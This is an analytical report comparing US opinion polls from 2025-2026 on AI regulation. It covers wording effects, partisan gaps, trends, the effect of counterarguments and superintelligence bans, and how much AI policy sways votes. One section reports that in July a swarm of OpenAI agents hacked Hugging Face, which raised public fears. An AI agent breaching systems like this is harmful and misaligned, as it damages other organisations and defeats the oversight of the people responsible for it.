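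In FLI's February survey, 72% agreed that independent safety standards should govern AI. Quinnipiac asked a tougher question in September, whether companies should be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support was 86%, with 9% opposed. Among respondents who gave an opinion, support was 86% in FLI's survey and 91% in Quinnipiac's. FLI's figure does not look inflated, though the exact difference means little because the polls were seven months apart and some people may not like telling an interviewer that they have no opinion.

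The results on human control are also similar. In FLI's survey, 83% agreed with the principle. In AP-NORC's, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### What the questions measure

The table groups the main results by what respondents had to judge.

| What respondents judged | Question, in brief | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
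| The government's record | Is it doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not? | Quinnipiac, March | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| The government's record | Has it done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Annenberg, spring | 65% too little, 8% too much, 26% about right |
| The government's record | Same question | Annenberg, summer | 68% too little, 8% too much, 22% about right |
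| A specific rule | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Quinnipiac, September | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| A specific rule | Ban AI images and audio in political ads, require disclosure, or neither? | Quinnipiac, March | 38% ban, 45% disclosure, 11% neither |
| Guardrails in general | How important is it for the US to establish them? | Quinnipiac, September | 74% very, 17% somewhat |
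| Priorities | Should safety come before innovation? | Quinnipiac, September | 81% safety |
| The pace of AI | Is it too fast, too slow or about right? | AP-NORC, September | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
| What companies should do | Stop, slow down or carry on? | Quinnipiac, September | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Trust | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | Quinnipiac, September | 74% little or none, 24% some or a lot |

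Three Quinnipiac results are 74%, but each measures something different. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in October found 74% support for regulation by a bipartisan agency. That result combines support for regulation with support for bipartisanship, so it can't confirm any of the Quinnipiac results.

Quinnipiac and Annenberg both asked in March about the government's record, but dissatisfaction was 9 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll. Chance could explain a gap of 4 or 5 points. The wording probably explains much of the rest, because Quinnipiac offered only "enough" or "not", while Annenberg also offered "about the right amount", which a quarter of its respondents chose.

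A middle answer similarly lowered the share of negative responses to a question about AI's impact. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected the reverse. NBC News, surveying registered voters a few weeks earlier, found that 57% thought the costs outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). Annenberg let people say that the positive and negative effects on the country would be equal. About a third did, and 42% expected a negative impact. The questions also differ in scope, since Annenberg asked about the United States over ten years.

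The answer "too little regulation" doesn't specify which rules respondents want. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated political ads and someone who wants a halt to superintelligence would both give it, though they might oppose each other's bill. The share who give this answer can also fall without anyone changing their mind about AI if Congress passes a law that satisfies these respondents.

Quinnipiac and AP-NORC asked different questions about the pace of AI development. In March, 51% told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. In September, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The 13-point difference doesn't show a rise in alarm, because only the AP-NORC question was about disapproval. Quinnipiac's was about surprise, and people can be surprised by the pace and still welcome it. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque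 who thought AI would keep progressing fast and said the speed "doesn't really bother" her.

The share of people who call the pace "too fast" also doesn't show how many want AI companies to slow down or stop. Quinnipiac, which polled the same week as AP-NORC, asked what the companies should do, and 77% chose slowing down or stopping, 13 points more than the 64% who called the pace too fast. Quinnipiac described stopping as a way to allow time to evaluate safety, which may have attracted people who didn't object to the pace itself. Slowing down was clearly more popular than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

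The finding that people choose safety over innovation is better supported because AP-NORC got the same ranking with a different method. Its respondents rated each priority separately instead of choosing between them. About eight in ten rated human control as extremely or very important, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

But the two September polls seem to conflict on China. Claims Journal reports that 69% told Quinnipiac it was important to stay ahead of China in AI. In AP-NORC's poll, just under half rated competing with China as extremely or very important. Quinnipiac's figure may include people who said "somewhat important", as its 91% for guardrails does. "Staying ahead" may also appeal to people who dislike the idea of "competing".

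People can also want AI rules without trusting the government to write them or companies to follow them. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of respondents said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power and 71% said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so many evidently believed both. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. Voters who think the government does too little about AI but expect it to do the job badly may be hard to win over to any particular bill.

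### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The published party breakdowns from other surveys support a modest version of FLI's claim that left and right agree.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government not doing enough (Quinnipiac, March) | 88% | 80% | 59% | 29 |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg, spring) | 77% | 61% | 53% | 24 |
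| Government has done too little (Annenberg, summer) | 80% | 61% | 58% | 22 |
| AI developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | - | 54% | 22 |
| Businesses not open enough about their use of AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 84% | 81% | 67% | 17 |
| Oppose data centers in their area (Annenberg, summer) | 69% | 53% | 54% | 15 |
| Ban or disclose AI in political ads (Quinnipiac, March) | 86% | 86% | 83% | 3 |

More than half of Republican respondents chose the cautious answer every time, though sometimes only narrowly. Annenberg interviewed 510 Republicans in the spring, so the 53% result has a margin of error of nearly 6 points and may not reflect a real majority. The 58% result in the summer is more likely to.

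Most Republicans who did not say "too little" were content with what the government had done. In the spring, 38% of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount and 7% thought it had done too much, compared with 9% of Democrats who said too much. This supports FLI's statement that neither side prefers fast development with minimal rules, at least if the people who want minimal rules are those who say there is already too much regulation.

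One possible reason for the gap is that Donald Trump runs the government in 2026, and Republicans may hesitate to say it is falling short, whatever they think of AI. The question on political ads fits this explanation because it asked what the federal government should do, and the parties largely agreed. Republicans leaned toward disclosure and Democrats were split between disclosure and a ban, but only about one in ten in either party wanted no rule. AP-NORC's question on pace fits less well because it doesn't mention the government's record, yet the parties were still 22 points apart. Trump has championed rapid AI development, so loyalty to him could influence that answer too, but Republicans may simply be less worried.

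Partisan gaps were larger in the other surveys than in FLI's. In FLI's poll, support for the overall vision was 16 points higher among Harris voters than among Trump voters. On regulation, Democrats were 22 to 29 points ahead of Republicans in the other surveys. Part of the difference between the surveys comes from comparing party members instead of presidential voters, and from questions about the government's record, which FLI did not ask.

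Opinions differed more by party than by experience with AI. In Annenberg's summer wave, 63% of frequent AI users and 71% of people who had not used it in the past month said the government had done too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on the spring wave, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), found that 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive still wanted more regulation.

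That report puts independents at 72% on the question, while Annenberg's later tables put them at 61% for the same wave. The later tables also count people who named no party as independents, which may explain the difference. The group had only 162 people, so the figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Some questions divide the parties. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to call it very important to limit AI's harm to the environment, Ortutay and Sanders report, while Republicans give more weight to economic growth and competition with China. Six in ten Democrats want the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans want it to act alone, according to Fox News (2026). A domestic safety standard with bipartisan support could therefore lose some of that support if it became part of a treaty.

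Questions that name politicians produce the widest partisan gaps. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap is still large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. When Quinnipiac asked registered voters in late September which party would do a better job on the issue, Democrats led Republicans by 42% to 29%, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But in an AP-NORC poll from about the same time, Democrats led by only 23% to 21%. The results probably differ mainly because AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, and 39% did. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when respondents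 volunteered it, which 13% did. AP-NORC also included adults who aren't registered to vote.

### What changed during the year

Only a few questions appeared more than once with the same wording, and most of the answers barely moved.

| Question | First result | Later result | Change | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | 65.4% (spring) | 67.9% (summer) | +2.5 | No |
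| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 41.9% (spring) | 39.5% (summer) | -2.4 | No |
| Oppose data centers in their area (Annenberg) | 48.9% (spring) | 60.6% (summer) | +11.8 | Yes |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | -2 | No |
| Oppose a data center in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65% (March) | 72% (September) | +7 | Yes |

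Annenberg's figures are the most reliable for measuring change because 1,241 people answered both times. When two surveys interview different people, a result can rise merely because the second sample happens to include more critics of AI. Annenberg could instead compare each person's summer answer with the same person's spring answer. If the two waves are equally precise, the variance of the change is

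variance of change = 2 × V × (1 − r)

where V is the variance of each wave's result and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. With different people in each wave, r is zero. On data centers it was 0.55, which cuts the variance by more than half.

Measured this way, the share who said the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval: -0.3 to +7.1). The interval barely includes zero, so opinion may have shifted slightly toward more regulation. Opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points (interval: 9.0 to 16.1).

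Republicans contributed a good deal to the second result. Their opposition to local data centers rose from 39% in the spring to 54% in July, a statistically significant increase. A majority of Democrats opposed them both times.

In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, compared with 74% in March 2026. If the earlier poll was about as precise as the later one, the 5-point rise is slightly more than chance would explain. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose much more, from 44% to 55%. Public opinion of AI had therefore already become more negative before FLI conducted its survey, and on this measure it was no more negative in September. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

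### The July breach and the September polls

A lot happened between the February survey and the September polls. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. This and other breaches fed fears of a catastrophe, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow work on the most advanced models. Around the beginning of September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, Common Dreams reported. Candidates in both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI, partly because voters blamed data centers for rising electricity prices.

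On 29 September, President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety measures, including outside assessments of their models. Quinnipiac had finished its interviews two days earlier and AP-NORC the day before, so neither poll measured the public's reaction to the agreement.

The 12-point difference between Quinnipiac's March and September results doesn't establish that the breach made people want more regulation, because the questions were different. In March, 74% thought the government was doing too little, while in September, 86% supported one particular requirement. Someone who was satisfied with the government in March might have supported that requirement then, too. Quinnipiac also found in September that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but its March release has no comparable figure.

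The repeated questions offer little support for the idea that rogue agents alarmed the public in general. If they had, the share of people expecting AI to do harm in their daily lives should have risen, but it did not. Perhaps people see a hacked company as remote from their own lives. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously.

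Opposition to data centers rose, but the breach probably didn't cause it. Annenberg found a large increase in its summer wave, and it conducted about half of those interviews in June, before the breach. Opponents also had more local reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of people who opposed a data center in their community cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

Even a clear rise in support for regulation after July would have had several possible causes. Amodei's promise, the Sanders bill and the election campaign all reached voters within a few weeks, and some of the politicians were reacting to the breach. A poll taken in late September measures the combined effect of these events, along with any trend already under way.

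Annenberg may have better evidence than it has published. It interviewed 652 people from 16 to 28 June and another 668 from 7 to 19 July, but its report combines the two groups. Separate results would show whether answers changed between June and July. Because the groups are small, a change would have to be about 7 points to stand out from chance, and the breach's effect would look smaller if some people were interviewed before the news spread.

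## What happens when questions state costs and counterarguments

Majorities of Americans still support AI rules when a question mentions a cost or gives the opponents' argument, but the majorities are usually smaller. Support also depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% of the same sample chose the ban over safety rules.

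Both results come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), whose June survey put questions in several formats to the same people.

### One sample, several formats

Three of the AI Policy Institute's questions asked people whether they agreed with a statement, without presenting an opposing view. On these questions, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

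Eight other questions described a proposal, gave the supporters' reasons and the critics' reasons, and asked whether respondents supported it.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | 70% | 14% | 17% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 69% | 14% | 17% |
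| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 64% | 16% | 19% |
| A permanent legal basis for the federal AI testing office | 64% | 17% | 20% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 55% | 26% | 19% |

Support averaged 65% for these proposals and 84% for the three statements. Opposition to the proposals was about 11 points higher, and the share answering "not sure" was about 8 points higher.

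The questions cover different subjects, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of counterarguments. An off switch sounds inexpensive and few people object to it, while government testing gives officials power over private companies. The off switch might have kept most of its support even if the question had included critics' arguments.

The table shows that support can differ between policies even when the counterarguments are almost the same. Critics of both the safety-test bill and government testing warned of slower AI development and too much government influence, but the bill had 12 points more support. Under the bill, companies would run the tests. The gap was larger among Democrats (72% for the bill and 56% for government testing) than among Republicans (72% and 65%). Some Democrats may not have wanted the Trump administration to do the testing.

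A poll by ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, is a closer match on subject. In May, ARI asked about 750 Republican voters whether the federal government should test advanced AI for national security risks before release, and 77% said yes, compared with 65% of the Republicans in AIPI's survey. ARI gave no counterargument, but it also told respondents that President Trump was considering the plan, so the 12-point difference combines the effects of both.

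The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) overstates how demanding its questions were. It says its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the question with the largest majority, 78% for mandatory guardrails to 8% for no regulation, gave no argument against guardrails. The guardrails option mentioned preventing bioweapons. The other option touched on liability by making users responsible for all illegal activity, but respondents could not reject that part without also choosing guardrails, so the 78% doesn't show who voters think should pay for harm.

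The report also understates differences between the parties. It gives the study's widest partisan gap as 11 points, on export controls, but AIPI's full results include a 17-point gap, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferring a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. A chart heading states that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but only 61% of them chose government-led safety standards over company-led ones.

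### Safety against innovation

Other pollsters ask people to choose between caution and progress in a single question. In a survey that ended on 1 August 2026, 59% of adults wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. The majority was larger in a Fox News poll in May, in which 80% of registered voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation and 19% did the reverse, as Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

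Gallup asked its version in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

The table compares these results with three similar ones. The last column leaves out people who did not choose a side.

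| Survey | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result | Cautious share of those choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% | 90% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% | 81% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 | About 80% |
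| Demand Progress, September 2025 (voters) | More government oversight, even if progress is slower | Faster progress, even with less oversight | 57% to 24% | 70% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% | 70% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation is the bigger risk, because China might take the lead | 43% to 33% | 57% |

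The cautious side won every time, but its share among respondents who picked a side ranged from 57% to 90%. Wording probably explains much of the range. Gallup's cautious answer was only to "maintain" rules, so people content with existing law could choose it. It also included data security, which hardly anyone opposes. Rutgers described the regulation as strict. The Fox News question in May was tilted because people who favor innovation generally think it serves the public interest too.

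Support for caution can hold up when a question mentions China. A Fox News poll did so in December, and eight in ten respondents still favored a "careful approach". But that approach need not involve any new law. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked about strict government regulation and warned that it might let China become the world leader, and almost a quarter of respondents were unsure. A month later, the polling firm Change Research asked voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead over China. A majority chose the rules, as Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

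None of these questions gives the size of the cost. A person who would accept a six-month delay in new AI products and a person who would accept a ten-year delay both choose "slower". The results show which goal people rank higher, but a legislator can't use them to decide how much delay is too much.

The gaps between the parties were small on these questions, at 5 points in the Rutgers survey, 6 in the May Fox News poll and 9 in Gallup's. On questions about the government's record they were 22 to 29 points, as one would expect if loyalty to Trump widened them. Rutgers data also support this explanation. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

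Age made more difference. In the May Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. Support among AIPI's youngest voters was also lower when the question offered an alternative. Among those aged 18 to 34, 74% wanted an off switch, but only 50% preferred required safety review to voluntary review.

### What liability and cooperation cost

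Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by the AI governance non-profit Fathom on principles like those in the declaration. In January and February 2026, 2,036 people rated 20 principles, rated some of them again with a trade-off stated, and then chose between competing positions.

Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* reports that accountability remained a top priority when respondents were told its downside, that it "creates liability risks for companies". This is a weak test, because people who want AI companies to pay for harm already want them to bear that risk. A harder test would mention a downside for respondents themselves, such as that the medicine chatbot might become more expensive or refuse to discuss doses at all.

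In Fathom's polling, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% if the United States would have to cede control. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes a general pattern in which consensus breaks "where competitiveness is at risk".

Support for international cooperation on AI was also lower in surveys that presented counterarguments or an alternative. The Program for Public Consultation's *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026) found that 77% favored working toward a treaty on large-scale AI programs, in a question that gave no arguments. When AIPI gave arguments on both sides, including that cooperation could give foreign governments influence over American companies, 55% supported shared safety standards. When Fox News asked voters in May to choose between coordinating regulation with other countries and acting alone, they split 51% to 49%. The differences in support are not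 all due to question format, because a treaty, shared standards and coordinated regulation are different proposals, but the 77% is not the public's settled view.

### How many people would ban superintelligence

The February survey found 69% support for a conditional prohibition of superintelligence. Other polls have results close to that, with one large exception.

| Survey | What would stop | Alternative offered | Result |
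|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Superintelligence, until there is consensus on safety and public support | None | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | None | 67% favor, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI, permanently or until it is safe | Developing it sooner | 64% |
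| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI more powerful than today's, until research shows it is safe | No regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same | Mandatory guardrails | 21% to 66% |

AIPI described the ban in almost identical words both times, so the change in the alternative must account for nearly all of the fall from 63% to 21%. The ban was a second choice for at least 42% of voters (63 minus 21), who chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. Depending on which question they cite, supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully report that voters side with them by more than three to one.

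The results are consistent if most voters prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. The 66% to 21% result applies to a legislature that is considering guardrails. The 63% result would matter more if Congress were deadlocked and a ban were the only bill that could pass.

AIPI found the same pattern with data centers. A ban on new data centers in the respondent's community, worded identically in both cases, had 57% support when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules and 38% when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems were subject to guardrails.

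The June result does not refute the 69% from February, because AIPI's ban was much broader. It would stop every system more powerful than existing ones, including the next version of an ordinary chatbot. A voter can consistently want guardrails for next year's models and a prohibition on superintelligence. Many evidently hold something like that view, since 82% of AIPI's respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. Neither survey offered a choice between prohibiting superintelligence and regulating it.

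The summer 2025 poll has the same limitation as the February item. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives the question, in which respondents read that "some experts" had proposed a pause but read nothing about anyone opposing one.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave respondents more to weigh in its autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, reported in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read a description of superhuman AI and judged reasons for and against building it. Two-thirds thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and about as many thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. The description was fairly balanced, though it said that many researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

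The 64% in that poll combines two positions, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately: 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The second group might agree with an AI company that promises to build such systems only when they are safe, and the dispute would then be over who decides whether they are.

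FLI also reported that only 5% of respondents to the same question wanted development as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark turned this into a claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Fortune (2025) reported. The 95% includes everyone who gave any other answer, including the roughly 11% of adults who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes and another 16% whom FLI's pollster classed as ambiguous. Many people in these two groups may dislike a race, but their answers don't establish that.

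The poll also asked about several policies one at a time. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause. At least 37% of respondents must have supported both (73 plus 64, minus 100). Because FLI didn't ask them to choose between the two, it could not learn which policy they would prefer.

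### After hearing both sides at length

In an experiment published in 2019, the research group GovAI randomly varied the wording of a question. Some Americans judged whether AI needs careful management, others whether robots do, and others whether both do. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the choice of term did not change the answers. This helps when comparing a survey about "AI" with one about "AI systems", but the experiment did not test whether arguments change answers. AIPI could have tested that by showing half its sample the off-switch statement alone and the other half the statement with the critics' reply.

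The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has the next best evidence. It presented arguments when it asked about AI proposals in summer 2025, then asked about similar proposals without arguments in February 2026, using the same panel suppliers.

The 2025 survey took about 20 minutes. Respondents read about the benefits and dangers of AI, and then about a proposal that AI programs must pass a test before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance coverage for a treatment. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it, alternating between the two sides. After rating all ten, they said how acceptable the proposal was and whether they favored it.

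The Program for Public Consultation found that 59% to 69% of respondents considered each opposing argument convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for each argument in favor. Many people therefore found both sides convincing. In the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

The most convincing objection, at 69%, was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. The argument that caution would hurt innovation convinced 60%. Statement B in the liability pair used the innovation argument. Nobody has tested whether the same ranking applies to liability, but if it does, an opposing statement about unaccountable officials or judges might have won over more than 15%.

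One objection held that testing is unnecessary because the law already makes the company that built a harmful AI program, or the organization that used it, pay for the harm. That argument convinced 62%, yet large majorities still wanted tests. Voters apparently don't see the right to sue after an injury as a substitute for preventing one. Because the objection assumed that companies are already liable, responses to it don't measure how much liability people want.

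The briefing was somewhat uneven. Three of the arguments in favor described harm to people, such as an AI program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while the arguments against were mostly abstract. An opponent of testing would have wanted a concrete example too, perhaps a patient who waited a year for a diagnostic tool that was ready to use.

Although 79% favored the proposal, only 70% rated it above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 was labeled "just tolerable". At least 9% of respondents therefore favored a proposal they found no better than tolerable.

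The table compares the survey with its shorter successor.

| Proposal | In favor after a briefing, 2025 | In favor without one, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before AI makes important decisions | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) | 80% | 86% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
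| A treaty against weapons that fire without human command | 74% | 79% |

On average, the briefing lowered support by less than 2 points. Chance could explain differences of 3 or 4 points, so only the results on labels and weapons suggest a real drop. Even those drops may reflect details that the shorter questions left out, such as a United Nations agency inspecting American weapons. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, concluded in its summary that the public is wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI.

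The briefed results look stronger than AIPI's partly because the briefed respondents had to choose between "favor" and "oppose". Excluding AIPI's undecided respondents, support was 85% for the bill on safety tests, 77% for formal review and 72% for government testing. The 79% support among briefed respondents is in the middle of that range. Among people who took a side, the majorities were thus similar whether the opposing case was short or long.

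### A poll from the technology industry

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wants one national policy on AI instead of separate state laws. Its poll of 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 found that 75% favored this, and TechNet put the figure in its headline.

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) has faults similar to those of the February survey. Voters chose between "a single national development policy" and 50 states "mandating" their own, with no option for the undecided. The full results show that TechNet asked this question twice. The national policy got 71% the first time, after questions about competition from China and a statement praising a national standard. Respondents then rated eight more statements supporting the industry's case, for example that state laws would weaken America's response to security threats. Only one question in the series gave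 the argument for state action, in a single sentence. Support for the national policy was 75% when TechNet repeated the choice, and TechNet publicized that result.

The series of arguments raised support by only 4 points, so even a sponsor that controlled the whole questionnaire could not move opinion far in a few minutes.

TechNet's summary also changes the meaning of one result. It reports that 68% think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect those authorities to set.

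The preference for national rules is nevertheless real. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) includes a neutral question on who should take the lead in regulating AI. The federal government was the choice of 52% and the states of 15%, while 33% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 78% chose the federal government, slightly more than in TechNet's poll. TechNet's format hid the third of the public with no opinion.

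TechNet did not ask how strict a single national policy should be. Voters who want tough federal safety tests and voters who want almost no rules could both choose a single policy, so the poll is no evidence that voters want light regulation.

It is also weak evidence for blocking state laws before Congress has passed anything to replace them. When AIPI asked voters about that directly in June, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. AIPI combines the last two groups to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could as fairly combine the 50% with the 16% and report that 66% want state rules to give way to federal ones, now or later. The 50% are in both totals, and their support for a bill to override state laws depends on whether it contains federal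 rules.

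## How much AI policy weighs in voters' choices

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI policy, even though most want stricter rules. In one poll just before the midterm elections of November 2026, 3% of respondents named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. In another just after, 1% said AI had driven their vote. Voters opposed data centers in nearly every local referendum on them that month, but those measures regulated construction, not AI companies' liability to people they harm.

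### Why a popular policy can decide few votes

Voters have to choose between candidates who hold positions on many issues, a tradeoff that survey respondents don't face when they support a single policy. AI liability changes a vote only if the voter cares about it more than most other issues, sees that the candidates disagree on it, and would otherwise have picked the other candidate.

Suppose 720 of 1,000 voters want AI companies held responsible for harm, as in the liability pair, but only 30 rank AI as their top issue. If 20 of those 30 see a difference between the candidates on AI, and 10 of the 20 already preferred the candidate stricter on AI for other reasons, the issue changes 10 votes, or 1% of the electorate. Each of those votes moves from one candidate to the other, so the margin shifts by two percentage points, which could decide a very close race.

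Many voters may see no difference between the parties on AI. In a poll NBC News published in March, voters trusted neither party to handle it.

The 72% figure also doesn't measure how strongly respondents feel, and the 15% who chose Statement B may care more about the subject. The win rates in the February survey don't measure this either, because respondents compared developer liability only with other AI principles, not with goals such as cheaper groceries.

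### How pollsters measure importance

An open question asks people to name the most important issue in their own words, and the pollster sorts the answers into categories. The Economist/YouGov (2026) included one in an early October poll of 1,381 registered voters. Because nobody suggests an answer, the results reflect what is already on people's minds. They can understate secondary concerns, and they depend heavily on how the pollster sorts the answers. For example, someone who blames a data center for a high electricity bill could be counted under "cost of living".

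Other pollsters have respondents choose from a list, so few respondents will name an issue that isn't on it. In late January, Echelon Insights asked 1,029 likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from 15 named issues (*January 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). The cost of living got 25%, political corruption 15% and the state of democracy 14%. AI was not among the 15, and only 4% chose "something else". Yet 63% of the same voters said government regulation of AI was necessary to protect the public interest, while 22% thought it could do more harm than good.

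The share of people who name AI as a voting issue is much higher when they can name several issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults in an October AP-NORC poll counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war. These figures total 337%, so respondents named an average of more than three of the five issues.

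Asking about an issue on its own, without competing issues, further inflates its apparent importance. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents didn't have to choose AI over any other issue, and someone who cares only about jobs would agree too.

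Asking people directly whether a candidate's position on AI would change their vote probably overstates the issue's importance the most. Toscano and Stone concluded from their early 2026 survey that Americans were willing to vote against candidates over AI. But such questions ask people to predict their behavior while thinking about little besides AI, and a real ballot also shows them a party label. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit polls opposed a new data center in their area and still voted overwhelmingly Republican. They did not necessarily vote against their views, since some of their Republican candidates may also have opposed data centers.

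### Where AI ranked before and after the midterms

The format of the question explains most of the spread in the results.

| Poll, 2026 | What respondents did | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, January | Picked one issue from a list | AI not listed | 4% "something else" |
| Poll for Alex Bores's group, September | Said which of 13 issues they cared about | AI | Last |
| AP-NORC, 8-12 October | Named the most important issues in their vote | AI | 35% |
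| Gallup, 1-19 October | Rated how important an issue was to their vote | Data center construction | 30% "extremely important" |
| NBC News, October | Chose the country's most important issue | AI data centers | 3% |
| Exit polls, November | Said how large a factor an issue was | AI data centers | Over half "crucial" or "major" |
| Cygnal, after the election | Chose what drove their vote | AI | 1% |

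*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of the 1,502 registered voters in the September poll thought AI was moving too fast, although AI came last among the issues they cared about. The low ranking is persuasive because the poll's sponsor had no reason to want it. The poll was for a new organization led by Bores, who had been a prominent target of the AI industry when he ran for Congress in New York.

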